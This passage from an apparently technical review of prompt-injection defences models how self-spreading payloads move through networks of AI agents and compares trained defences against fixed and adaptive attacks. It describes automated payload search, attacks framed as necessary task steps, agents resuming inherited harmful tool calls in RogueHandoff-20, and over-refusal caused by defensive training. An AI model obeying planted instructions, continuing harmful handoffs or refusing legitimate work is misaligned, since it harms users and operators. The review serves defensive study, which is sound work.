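The matrix is useful because contact patterns can decide whether an outbreak grows, even when average susceptibility stays the same. As a made-up example, suppose half of the agents run a model with q = 0.6, the other half run one with q = 0.1, and every infected agent exposes two others. If agents contact both models equally, R0 is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 and outbreaks die out. If each agent contacts only agents running its own model, R0 among the agents with q = 0.6 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so that half can sustain an outbreak.

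Wu and colleagues' benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, tests whether an agent continues harmful work begun by another. They did not measure contact rates, recovery rates or onward spread, so they have only part of what the matrix requires. They say that R0 has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be taken directly from a benchmark score. They also distinguish the growth of an outbreak from how often outbreaks start. Training that makes agents less likely to misbehave spontaneously reduces the number of first cases, but not the number of agents each case infects.

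These formulas also assume that q and d stay the same from hop to hop. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models malicious code spreading through the saved skills of coding agents, explicitly assumes that a copy written by an agent is about as likely to be copied again as the planted original. In the chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, later carriers succeeded less often than the original one, which suggests that a first-hop measurement can overstate R. It would understate R if a variant spread better than the original.

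### How many agents need protection?

Suppose a share v of the agents carries a protection that lowers their susceptibility by a proportion e. The share v is the coverage, and e is the efficacy. If agents meet at random, an exposure reaches an unprotected agent with probability 1 − v and infects it with probability q. It reaches a protected agent with probability v and infects it with probability q(1 − e). The average susceptibility is therefore q(1 − ve), and

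R = dq(1 − ve)

Setting R = 1 gives the critical coverage

v = (1 − 1/R0)/e

If d = 10 and q = 0.5, then R0 = 5. With an efficacy of 0.9, about 89% of agents must be protected to stop an outbreak. With an efficacy of 0.75, the required coverage would be 107%, which is impossible. Even if every agent had the protection, R would be 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is above 1, so the outbreak would still grow. Protection can stop an outbreak only if its efficacy exceeds 1 − 1/R0, which is 0.8 here.

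| Efficacy | Coverage | R | Average outbreak size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 0.995 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.725 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1.25 | no finite limit |

These figures are all calculations, but they suggest that efficacy will often matter more than coverage for resistance trained into a model's weights. A company that runs all its agents on one model can give them all the resistance by replacing that model. Whether an outbreak dies out then depends only on whether R0(1 − e) is below 1. Coverage matters more in an open network, where many owners choose their own models.

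Protection may also reduce how much an agent transmits after it has been infected. Suppose a protected agent that becomes infected causes a proportion f fewer exposures than an unprotected one. Treating protected and unprotected agents as two types in the next-generation matrix gives

R = dq[1 − v + v(1 − e)(1 − f)]

This is equivalent to raising the efficacy from e to 1 − (1 − e)(1 − f). A protection with e = 0.75 that also halves onward exposures has a combined efficacy of 0.875. The example network then needs about 91% coverage, whereas even full coverage was not enough without the reduction in exposures. Such an effect is plausible because, in the chains studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, carriers infected far more of the agents they met when the payload was in the file feeding their system prompt. Training that kept payloads out of that file might reduce spread even if agents still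 wrote them elsewhere. But carriers with the payload in that file may have differed from other carriers in other ways, so the difference in their infection rates is not an estimate of f.

Protection can also wear off. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) includes a vaccinated group in its epidemic model whose protection decays, for instance because later fine-tuning changes the model or attackers change the payload. If the rates are constant, keeping coverage at 89% requires each unprotected agent to gain protection at eight times the rate at which each protected agent loses it.

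### When every agent runs the same model

The formulas above treat each exposure as an independent chance of infection. This is often reasonable for a human disease, because people differ in their immune systems and past infections. But copies of one language model have identical weights, so their chances of infection are not independent.

Suppose a test finds that attacks on a model succeed 5% of the time. This could mean that every exposure to any payload carries a 5% risk. At a fan-out of d = 10, R is then 0.5, and an average outbreak infects two agents. It could also mean that 95% of payloads never work and 5% always do. Those 5% would have an R of 10 and spread through the network. Both cases are hypothetical, and real models lie somewhere between them, because agents have different contexts and a model's output varies from run to run. The risk of a large outbreak depends on the share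 of payloads whose own success rate is above 1/d, which can't be worked out from the average success rate alone.

The difference is large because an attacker can choose the payload. If 5% of payloads always work, someone who tests 50 unrelated ones on a private copy of the model has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, for example, an automated search tested candidate payloads on GPT-5.6 Luna in 4,002 runs, and 13% of those runs reached a second hop. The payload it selected reached a second hop in 57% of runs on new networks with new attack goals. The calls to Luna during the search cost about $200. The candidates were not a random sample because the search learned from its failures, but a real attacker's candidates would not be random either.

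The same applies to protection. If an efficacy of 0.9 means fine-tuning reduces the risk of every payload by 90%, the example network goes from R0 = 5 to R = 0.5. If it means fine-tuning blocks 90% of payloads completely and has no effect on the other 10%, R is still 5 for those, even with every agent protected. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run each payload many times and report the spread of success rates. Wu and colleagues ran each RogueHandoff-20 scenario once per model and condition, which is too few runs to distinguish a scenario that always works from one that works half the time.

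Using several models should weaken the correlation, but perhaps not by much. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP, another model that reads images. An image optimised against both models had infected nearly all the agents of each kind by the end. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models on a leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated. This is only indirect evidence, because the comparison measured wrong answers to test questions rather than infections. Many systems have even less variety than the population Gu and colleagues tested. Of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 ran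 on the GPT-4 family.

### Hubs, repeated contacts and small groups

Random mixing also assumes that agents have similar numbers of contacts. Imagine 100 agents connected at random, of which 90 have two contacts and ten have 20. Multiplying the average of 3.8 contacts by q = 0.2 gives R = 0.76, which is too low. A payload reaches well-connected agents more often because more connections lead to them. An agent infected through one of its contacts has 10.5 other contacts on average, which makes R about 2.1. Fully protecting ten agents chosen at random lowers R to about 1.9, while protecting the ten with 20 contacts lowers it to about 0.1.

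*Share-Borne AI Virus* found some support for this. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their network. The study suggests screening such assistants' documents first but did not test this. However, across its 36 smaller networks, none of the structural measures it tried, such as the average number of contacts, predicted the final share of infected assistants when results from the four models were pooled. These networks were all small, random and connected, so they may have been too alike for structure to matter. Wang and Saxena cite other work in which highly connected networks spread attacks further and hierarchies coped better with faulty agents than flat teams did.

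In a straight chain, the extreme case, each agent can infect only the next one, so R can't exceed q and the outbreak eventually ends unless the payload works every time.

Repeated contact with the same agent usually lowers R, because an agent can't be newly infected twice. If each exposure has a 50% chance of causing infection (q = 0.5), ten exposures spread over ten clean agents cause five infections on average, while ten exposures of one agent cause at most one. The reduction is smaller for weak payloads. If each exposure carries an independent 5% risk, an agent exposed ten times has a 40% chance of infection, which is close to the average of 0.5 infections from exposing ten different agents once each. A protection that looks strong in a single-exposure test can therefore fail in a team whose agents exchange messages often.

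It is doubtful, though, that repeated exposures are independent. In the 30-assistant networks, 90% of the infected assistants that had not started with a planted document caught the payload from the first infected document they read. Yet one Luna assistant read six infected documents without adopting the goal, which would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of happening if each reading had carried an independent 69% risk. Something in that assistant's context may have protected it consistently, although one case among 90 Luna assistants is weak evidence.

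In a small group, R also falls quickly as clean agents run out. Under random mixing, R at any point equals R0 times the share of agents still clean, so with R0 = 5 it drops below 1 once 80% are infected. This probably explains much of the decline in R after step 15 in the document networks. The rest is partly an artefact, because assistants infected late had little time to infect others before the runs ended. The threshold is of limited use for a team of six. At R = 0.8, an outbreak in a large network would infect an average of five agents before dying out, which is almost the whole of such a team.

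## How is a model trained to ignore injected instructions?

Fine-tuning aims to lower the susceptibility q, the chance that one exposure infects a clean agent. Developers plant an instruction in the data of an ordinary task and train the model to answer as if the instruction were absent. The methods differ mainly in how they score the model's answers and in how hard the planted instructions are to resist.

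### The common recipe

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a recipe that most recent methods build on. The developers start with Cleaned-Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests, and keep the examples that come with data to work on. For each one, they pick another example at random and insert its instruction at the beginning or end of the first example's data. They then run the original model on the first task without the insertion to get the good answer, and on the inserted instruction alone to get the bad answer. This produces about 19,000 training cases without anyone writing or labeling answers by hand.

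The planted instructions are also everyday requests, since they come from the same dataset. This is useful because the model has to learn not to follow instructions in the data, even when they look harmless.

The method also depends on labeling messages as trusted or untrusted. The software puts the user's request in one type of message and untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, in another. It also has to stop text in an untrusted message from starting a trusted one. Fine-tuning teaches the model what the labels mean, but the operator still has to apply them correctly. Chen and colleagues do not cover malicious users, so direct jailbreaks are a separate problem.

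*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example that works for every method. A user asks a model to explain a term, and the data is a short passage about biodiversity that ends with a planted instruction to add a sentence saying that winter comes after autumn. The good answer only explains biodiversity, and the bad answer is the winter sentence. In practice, models often give a mixed answer that explains biodiversity soundly and then adds the winter sentence.

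In the formulas below, x is the clean input and x′ is the same input with the planted instruction. The good answer is y⁺ and the bad one is y⁻. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, and π₀(y | x) is that probability for the original model, which stays fixed.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest objective raises the probability of the good answer to the injected input:

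L = −log π(y⁺ | x′)

The model reads the passage containing the winter instruction, and training adjusts the weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) of the plain explanation of biodiversity more likely. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 method called StruQ did this with hand-designed injections.

An agent's answer is a series of actions. He et al. recorded the original model's actions as it completed a task in a clean environment, then added an injection to one tool's output and trained the model to take the same actions.

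The model practises only on recorded answers, so it has no training on how to recover if it starts to write the winter sentence once deployed. It can also learn to be too cautious. He and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks with mail, banking, travel and chat tools. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of the tasks before supervised fine-tuning and between 15.5% and 29.9% afterwards, depending on which attacks were in the training data.

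### Preference optimisation

SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign, both from 2025, train on the good and the bad answer together. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

m = β [log(π(y⁺ | x′)/π₀(y⁺ | x′)) − log(π(y⁻ | x′)/π₀(y⁻ | x′))]

The margin m starts at zero and grows as the model comes to prefer the biodiversity explanation to the winter sentence more strongly than the original model did. The constant β, set to 0.1 in these studies, controls how strongly a change in preference affects the loss. Once m is large, the loss is nearly flat and the example has little further effect on the weights.

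Chen and colleagues argue that this measures progress from the wrong place. The original model's behaviour on the injected input is exactly what the training is meant to remove, yet DPO keeps the new model close to it. Their loss, SecPO, replaces π₀(y | x′) with π₀(y | x) for both answers:

m = β [log(π(y⁺ | x′)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x′)/π₀(y⁻ | x))]

Given the clean passage, the original model would almost never write the winter sentence. The new model's margin now stays below zero until it makes that sentence about as unlikely, relative to the good answer, as the original model did.

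For a single example, both losses push the weights in the same direction but with different strength. Suppose the planted instruction shifts the original model's log-odds towards the winter sentence by 50. With β = 0.1, the SecPO margin is then always 5 below the DPO margin. When the DPO margin is 3, DPO's push is at 5% of its maximum, while SecPO's is still at 88%. SecPO therefore keeps pushing strongly for longer on the examples where the injection most affected the original model. In training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of the bad answers fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO.

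Chen and colleagues also prove that minimising their loss is equivalent to staying close to an ideal model that treats every injected input as if it were clean. But the proof assumes that preferences follow a certain statistical model, and they do not show that their training pairs fit it. Their comparison of the two losses on the same attacks, described below, is better evidence.

### Reinforcement learning against an automated attacker

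In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. He and colleagues score an agent's run as

r = u × (1 − a)

where u is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and a is 1 if it carried out the injected one. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same input and compares each score with the group's average:

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

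If two of eight answers explain biodiversity without the winter sentence, A is about +1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the other six. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely.

The score covers the whole answer, so a good explanation with the winter sentence added gets the same −0.6 as the winter sentence alone. Training then discourages the explanation along with the mistake. An agent that resists the injection but stops halfway through the user's task also gets −0.6.

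The planted instructions can come from a second model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write injections that work on the original model. Every successful injection goes into the training set. He and colleagues found that a more successful attacker often did not provide better training. They compared two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 tasks with Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on each set of attacks separately and tested both resulting models against three new attacks. The most successful of these worked in 47.5% of cases after training on PISmith's injections and in 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

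The proposed explanation is that an attacker that finds one working trick keeps rewording it, so the model sees thousands of versions of that trick during training and few other tricks. A self-propagating payload built on a different trick would then spread almost as easily as if the model had no such training.

The attacker in PIPETTE therefore gets a bonus for new tricks. The system keeps a catalogue of tricks already found, and a language model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the catalogue explains each new successful injection. The bonus is 1 minus this rating. When a model was trained on this attacker's injections, the most successful of the three new attacks worked in 20% of cases after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. These tests used 40 cases, so 2.5% is a single success. He and colleagues have not checked the language model's ratings against human judgement.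 The training sets also differed in size, so the variety of injections may not fully explain the results.

### Distillation from the clean context

Distillation trains one model to match the outputs of another, called the teacher. Here, the teacher is the original model reading the input without the injection, so it can't obey the injected instructions. Developers can provide this clean input only in training, when they know which text they planted.

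In SecOPD, the model first answers the injected input in its own way. Each token z_t of that answer then gets its own score:

A_t = log π₀(z_t | x, z_<t) − log π(z_t | x′, z_<t)

where z_<t is the part of the answer already written. The words explaining biodiversity are about as likely with the clean passage as with the injected one, so their scores are near zero. Now suppose the model begins the winter sentence with a word it gave a probability of 80%, and the teacher gives that word 0.01%. Its score is about −9. Training makes the start of the winter sentence much less likely and leaves the explanation alone, which GRPO's single score cannot do.

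Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, take the clean answer instead of the model's own attempt. At every position i in that answer, they store the teacher's probabilities for the next token, q_i. They then train the model to reproduce them:

L = Σ_i KL(q_i ‖ π(· | h′_i))

Here h′_i is everything before position i, with or without the injection. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. At the end of the explanation, the teacher gives almost all its probability to ending the answer, so the loss is high if the model in training still gives significant probability to starting another sentence. Training on the clean versions of the context preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. But because the training text always matches the clean answer, the model isn't trained to stop once it has started to obey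 an injection.

PIPETTE combines reinforcement learning with scores for single tokens. The model reads the injected input twice, once with an added note that quotes the injection and says to ignore it, and once with a note that says to obey it. A token's extra score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the first note to its probability with the second. The winter sentence is much more likely with the second note, so its score is strongly negative. Before this stage, the model learns to check in its written reasoning whether a tool's output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's task.

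In He and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, training with the whole-run reward alone cut the success rate of one fixed attack from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token scores lowered it to 1.4%. The token scores had a larger effect on ordinary tasks. The model completed 61.9% of them before training, 60.8% after training with the reward and the checks, and 65.0% after training with the token scores as well.

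### Instruction-hierarchy training

The recipe above has two levels, trusted and untrusted. Instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, extends this to a ranking of instructions by source, like the vendors' rankings in the first section. The model learns to follow an instruction to add a sentence about winter when it comes from the user, but to ignore it when it appears in a retrieved document. Developers can teach the ranking with any of the objectives above. Peng and colleagues report that IH-Challenge, a 2026 training dataset for the hierarchy, is used with GRPO-style training.

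OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, but a model trained this way can still be easy to hijack. In tests by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, five fixed attacks succeeded against it in 47.3% of cases on average, and an adaptive attack succeeded in 92.5%. After further training with PIPETTE, these rates fell to 2.2% and 10.0%. The results don't show how much the hierarchy helped, because no version of the model without it exists for comparison.

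### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Meta-SecAlign reported single-digit success rates for attackers, but the attacks were fixed, written in advance without regard to the model they would face. An adaptive attack is tailored to the particular defence. PISmith trains an attacking model against the defended one, then gives it ten tries at each new case. Genetic search keeps a pool of injections, has a language model vary the ones that came closest to working, and makes up to 800 attempts per case. TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, also with up to 800 attempts per case.

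Chen and colleagues ran these attacks on Qwen3.6-27B with different defences. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts works. SEP is a benchmark of text tasks, each with an unrelated planted instruction.

| Attack | Attempts per case | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecOPD | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed templates | 6 | 98.9% | 2.9% | – | 1.8% |
| SEP, PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |
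| SEP, TAP | up to 800 | 100% | 90.1% | – | 12.5% |
| SEP, genetic search | up to 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search | up to 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | – | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign does almost as well as SecPO on the fixed templates, but against every adaptive attack it is barely better than no defence. The fixed templates closely resemble the ones in its training data, so the test mostly measured whether the model recognised them. The figure is also unstable. Peng and colleagues, using their own training run and different judges, measured 28.9% for the same method on the same model and benchmark.

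Fixed attacks can also be hard to resist if they look different from the training data. DTaP is a collection of strong injections in realistic agent tasks. Of the 1,838 injections that Chen and colleagues tested, 50.8% succeeded against the undefended Qwen model and 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign. SecPO cut the success rate to 7.6%.

SecOPD's result depends heavily on the attacker, so a defence tested against one adaptive attack may be weak against another. Peng and colleagues' headline figure of 9.0% is a large improvement on the 61.2% they measured for GRPO. But genetic search succeeded against SecOPD in 86.7% of cases, and on DTaP, SecOPD did little better than the undefended model (48.4% against 52.4%, with the model's reasoning switched on).

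SecPO seems to be stronger because of both its new loss and the better attacks used in training. For each training example, an attacking model made 240 attempts to break the current version of the model, and the training used the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers reused the same injections to train the larger Qwen model. With the old DPO loss, the stronger injections cut the success rate of genetic search on SEP from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss cut it to 13.3%. Using the same injections in SecOPD's training cut the success rate against it from 86.7% to 34.4%. The resistance also carried over to instructions written on images, although the training used only text. Up to 1,600 attempts per case produced no successes for any of three attack goals.

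These percentages measure something different from the susceptibility q in the previous section. The 8.8% is closer to the share of situations in which a determined attacker found an injection that worked. Repeated attempts can break most cases even if each one rarely works. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 800 attempts would break 98% of cases. Genetic search also tailors an injection to each case, whereas a self-propagating payload has to work on one agent after another, in contexts its author has never seen.

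The attacks that still work on SecPO tend to present the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the agent wrote extra code with weak cryptography after reading in a project's README file that the tests required it. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. These attacks resemble the file-deleting payload, which spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 because its text made the deletion look helpful.

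Finding a successful attack on SecPO in AgentDojo also cost more, on average $34.90 instead of $5.92. That may matter to an attacker who has to pay for each victim, but the author of a self-propagating payload pays only once if the payload works on many agents.

### Who has tested the newest methods?

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner co-authored StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and SecPO, so comparisons among these methods mostly come from one group. The group has been frank about its earlier failures, and the 86.7% for SecOPD comes from a later paper by the same group.

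He and colleagues, who were developing a rival method, also tested SecOPD. On 40 AgentDojo cases, genetic search succeeded in 30% against SecOPD and 70% against the undefended model. TAP succeeded in 15% against SecOPD and 40% against the undefended model. SecOPD therefore gives real protection in agent tasks, but less than the 9.0% might suggest. They also tested Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B, where genetic search succeeded in five of 40 cases, compared with seven for the undefended model.

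The figures for SecPO, RAISED and PIPETTE come from their own developers. SecPO's 8.8% on AgentDojo represents seven successful attacks in 80 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 17%. All the AgentDojo runs in that study also used a second defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. The original version of genetic search had no public code, but one of its authors confirmed that Chen and colleagues had reproduced it correctly. Chen and colleagues have released the trained model and a cheaper version of the attack that costs under $200 for all 80 cases, so an outside test would be easy to run.

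PIPETTE held genetic search to a 5% success rate on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with SecPO's 8.8%, but it faced a weaker attack. That attack made 248 attempts per case and used an attacking model with only 4 billion parameters, whereas Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, RAISED cut those attacks' success rate on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. Meta-SecAlign's recipe, called SecAlign++, did about as well at 1.1%, but it has a poor record against adaptive attacks, so neither result is strong evidence that a defense would withstand them.

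### The cost in ordinary tasks

An agent that refuses every request can't be hijacked, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of useful work. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that models completed when they were not under attack.

| Method | Model | Measured by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 40.2% | 15.5–29.9% |
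| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 40.2% | 29.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | Chen and colleagues | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| SecAlign++ | Gemma-4-12B | Dhouib and colleagues | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| GRPO | Qwen3.6-27B | Peng and colleagues | 92.8% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | Qwen3.6-27B | Peng and colleagues | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| SecOPD | Qwen3.6-27B | He and colleagues | 93.8% | 84.5% |
| SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B | Chen and colleagues | 89.7% | 90.7% |
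| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | Dhouib and colleagues | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| PIPETTE | Qwen3.6-27B | He and colleagues | 93.8% | 92.8% |

With 97 tasks, one percentage point is about one task, so the small changes are probably noise. SecPO, RAISED and PIPETTE appear to barely lower the score, but all three figures come from the developers. SecOPD lost two points in its developers' test and nine in the outside test.

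Average scores can hide a model's failure to follow legitimate instructions in tool outputs. Dhouib and colleagues describe an agent whose user has asked it to change a password and finish the job alone. A tool's output includes an instruction to supply a verification code, which the agent could look up with its other tools. The original model fetches the code and completes the change. A model with an earlier form of defensive training asks the user for the code instead. Its training had penalized it for following instructions in tool outputs and had given it little practice at following legitimate ones. RAISED therefore has the model generate its own practice tasks, many of which it can complete only by acting on what a tool returns.

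The difference shows on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents have to change their plans in response to what they read. On Gemma, SecAlign++ reduced the share of completed tasks from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED kept it at 60.0%. SecPO left Qwen3.6-27B unchanged at 71.7%. Training against injections may also reduce task completion in commercial models. Chen and colleagues measured 70.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and their inspection found that excessive refusals explained much of Opus 5's lower score.

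Some of the lost performance may come from how much training changes the model's behaviour overall. Dhouib and colleagues took the original Gemma model's answers to 500 ordinary questions and compared each trained model's next-token probabilities on them with the original's. With the same training data and number of steps, supervised fine-tuning moved the probabilities 44 times as far as RAISED's objective did, and DPO moved them 29 times as far. They did not show that this drift causes the lost performance, but an objective that trains the model to copy the original's behaviour on clean inputs has an obvious advantage in limiting drift.

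### What the benchmarks leave out

SEP counts an attack as successful when the model's answer carries out the planted instruction, and AgentDojo does so when the agent calls the malicious tool. Neither measures whether the agent then copies the planted text into a message, a shared document or its own notes. The attack success rate may therefore overstate the spread, if a hijacked agent leaks a file but passes nothing on, or understate it, if an agent that resists the instruction still saves the text or quotes it to a colleague.

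The model is trained to give the answer it would have given without the planted text, which probably helps keep the payload out of its output in some cases, such as summaries. But if the user asks the agent to forward an email word for word, the correct result contains the payload. Chen and colleagues distinguish between leaving injected content out of an answer and handling it safely when the task requires including it. Their training data teach the first, and they suggest that the second would need different data.

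A model trained in this way may also fail to warn others about an injection. Peng and colleagues point out that SecOPD trains the model to reason as if there were no injection, so its reasoning contains no sign that it encountered one. In the chain experiments described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the payload from its own files and warned its partner. A model that behaves as though the payload were absent would probably do neither, leaving it in the mailbox or the notes for another agent to find. PIPETTE's reasoning checks might produce a warning, but He and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would receive it.

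All of these methods train one agent at a time, and each test ends when that agent's task ends. Each attempt in AgentDojo's genetic search starts in a fresh environment, and no second agent reads what the first one wrote. To learn how trained resistance affects spread, researchers would have to pass the trained agent's messages and saved files to a second agent and count how often the second agent became infected.

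## Does trained resistance hold when the message comes from another agent?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the training methods just described work against messages from other agents. Their benchmarks plant the instruction in an email, a file or a web page, where ignoring it is always right. An agent can't ignore every instruction from the agents it works with, because acting on their instructions is part of its job.

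In the office example from the first section, the coordinator might tell a coding agent to fix a login bug that the user never mentioned to the coding agent. The coding agent has to judge whether the instruction serves the user's purpose, but a coordinator that has adopted a payload may write messages that look much like its earlier ones. Another agent can also answer the coding agent's objections, which a web page can't do.

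Operators could make their agents more suspicious, as the social-network setting did in experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, but suspicious agents may work together less well. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that defences that reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also reduce cooperation between agents.

An agent may be able to exchange messages with other agents without its operator knowing. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, many of which run separate tests in parallel. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, put each test in its own container, an isolated software environment, but by default all the containers shared a network. The researchers used the agent's ordinary tools to pass data from one container to another. They supplied the address themselves, so this does not show that an agent would find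 the channel on its own. Text sent this way would at least arrive as a tool result, which training against injections covers. Half-finished work that an agent takes over is less like the cases in that training.

### RogueHandoff-20

RogueHandoff-20, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of inherited harmful work, has 20 scenarios covering tasks such as software releases, refunds, medical privacy and cloud recovery. Each scenario gives the agent two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that commits a specific violation and a fourth that completes the task safely. The inspection tools show that policy forbids the harmful action.

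Every model faced each scenario in three conditions. It received a legitimate task in the normal condition and a malicious request in the direct condition. In the handoff condition, it received a history in which an agent had accepted the same malicious request, made both inspections and called the harmful tool, but had not received a result. The only new message was "Continue". A version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals had written the histories in advance.

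A log outside the agent's control recorded what the tools did. A run counted as harmful only if the tested model itself made the harmful call and the call took effect. The pending call in the history was never executed, so the model had to issue it again for the run to count.

Some providers reject a conversation history that ends in an unanswered tool call, so the researchers wrote the pending call out as text for two of the models. The results for those two are not directly comparable with the results for the other four.

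| Model | Pending call | Normal | Direct | Handoff | Harm only after handoff / only after direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | tool call | 0% | 90% | 95% | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | tool call | 5% | 40% | 85% | 9 / 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | tool call | 0% | 10% | 40% | 7 / 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | tool call | 0% | 20% | 55% | 7 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, second provider | text | 0% | 60% | 100% | 8 / 0 |
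| GPT-5.5, through a third party | text | 0% | 21% | 53% | 5 / 0 |

In the four models that received a real tool call, the handoff raised the harm rate by 5, 45, 30 and 35 percentage points. The last column compares the two attack conditions scenario by scenario. For DeepSeek, the outcome changed in nine scenarios, and all nine became harmful. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a result this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%. The same test gives 1.6% for GLM-5.3 and 7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, without a correction for testing several models. Provider blocks left GPT-5.5 with only 18 complete pairs, in which the increase was 28 points.

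The Qwen model at the top of both ranges is the one with weakened refusals that wrote the histories, so its rates of 90% and 95% are weak evidence about ordinary models. The other three models with real tool calls carried out 10% to 40% of the direct requests and 40% to 85% of the inherited ones. That gap is still large, and it suggests that a model's refusal of a harmful request poorly predicts what it will do when the same request arrives half-completed.

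The researchers also shortened the histories, keeping about 25%, 50% or 75% of the earlier agent's output. DeepSeek did no harm at any of these lengths, but did harm in 85% of runs with the complete history. In the shortened runs, it always ran out of time or left the task unresolved, so the lack of harm reflects inaction rather than recovery. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of 60 shortened runs, and in all six the shortened history happened to end with a complete tool call. None of the 38 runs whose history was cut off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text led to harm.

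Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations. The model may treat the earlier agent's intention as already approved, or it may take the next step that fits the history. The accurate inspection results may make the wrong action seem more credible, and a fully written tool call may influence the model more than a description of the same action. They propose testing all eight combinations of observations, plan and pending action to separate these explanations, but have not yet done so.

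The benchmark also differs from a typical message between agents. The history takes the place of the tested model's own earlier steps and includes the original malicious request, so the model seems to be resuming a job it had agreed to do. Another agent would more often send a plan or a request without that history. The results therefore apply most directly to agents that take over a session or resume one after an interruption.

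The researchers ran each scenario only once in each condition, so by their calculation, the true rate for normal tasks could be as high as 14% where they observed 0%. All the histories came from one model, and each run covered a single handoff.

RogueHandoff-20 tests existing models and does not train any. Wu and colleagues propose training agents on misleading plans and unsafe pending actions from other agents, and separately on recovering after adopting such a plan. They offer no evidence yet that this training works.

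### Training a team under attack

A few researchers have trained agents inside a team. In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a chain of three agents that analysed a problem, solved it and checked the answer. During training, they picked one agent as the first victim and inserted attack prompts into its response and those of every agent after it. They wanted to simulate contagion, but a resistant agent could not stop the text from reaching the next one because the researchers inserted it themselves at each step.

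The agents shared one set of weights and learned through GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. A safe final answer earned 1 point, a correct one earned another 0.5, and unsafe or incorrect answers were penalized. The system mutated and recombined attack prompts and kept those that worked best, but it did not train the attackers.

Training lowered the attack success rate on all three sets of harmful prompts. For teams of 1.5-billion-parameter models, it fell from 69% to 48% on HarmBench, from 23% to 17% on JailBreakV and from 17% to 13% on MultiJail. For 3-billion-parameter models, it fell by 5 to 8 points. The trained teams also solved slightly more maths problems. These are modest gains on small models. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against an untrained team of 7-billion-parameter models, less often than against the trained 1.5-billion-parameter team.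 For HarmBench and JailBreakV, an already jailbroken model answered first and three other agents decided in turn whether to agree, so these tests measure whether a team endorses a harmful answer.

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, trains the attackers too. It first teaches the attacking models known jailbreak techniques, then trains attackers and defenders together. The defenders' reward depends on both their own responses and the team's final answer. If the reward depended only on the final answer, an agent could behave unsafely and still earn the full reward when a teammate corrected it.

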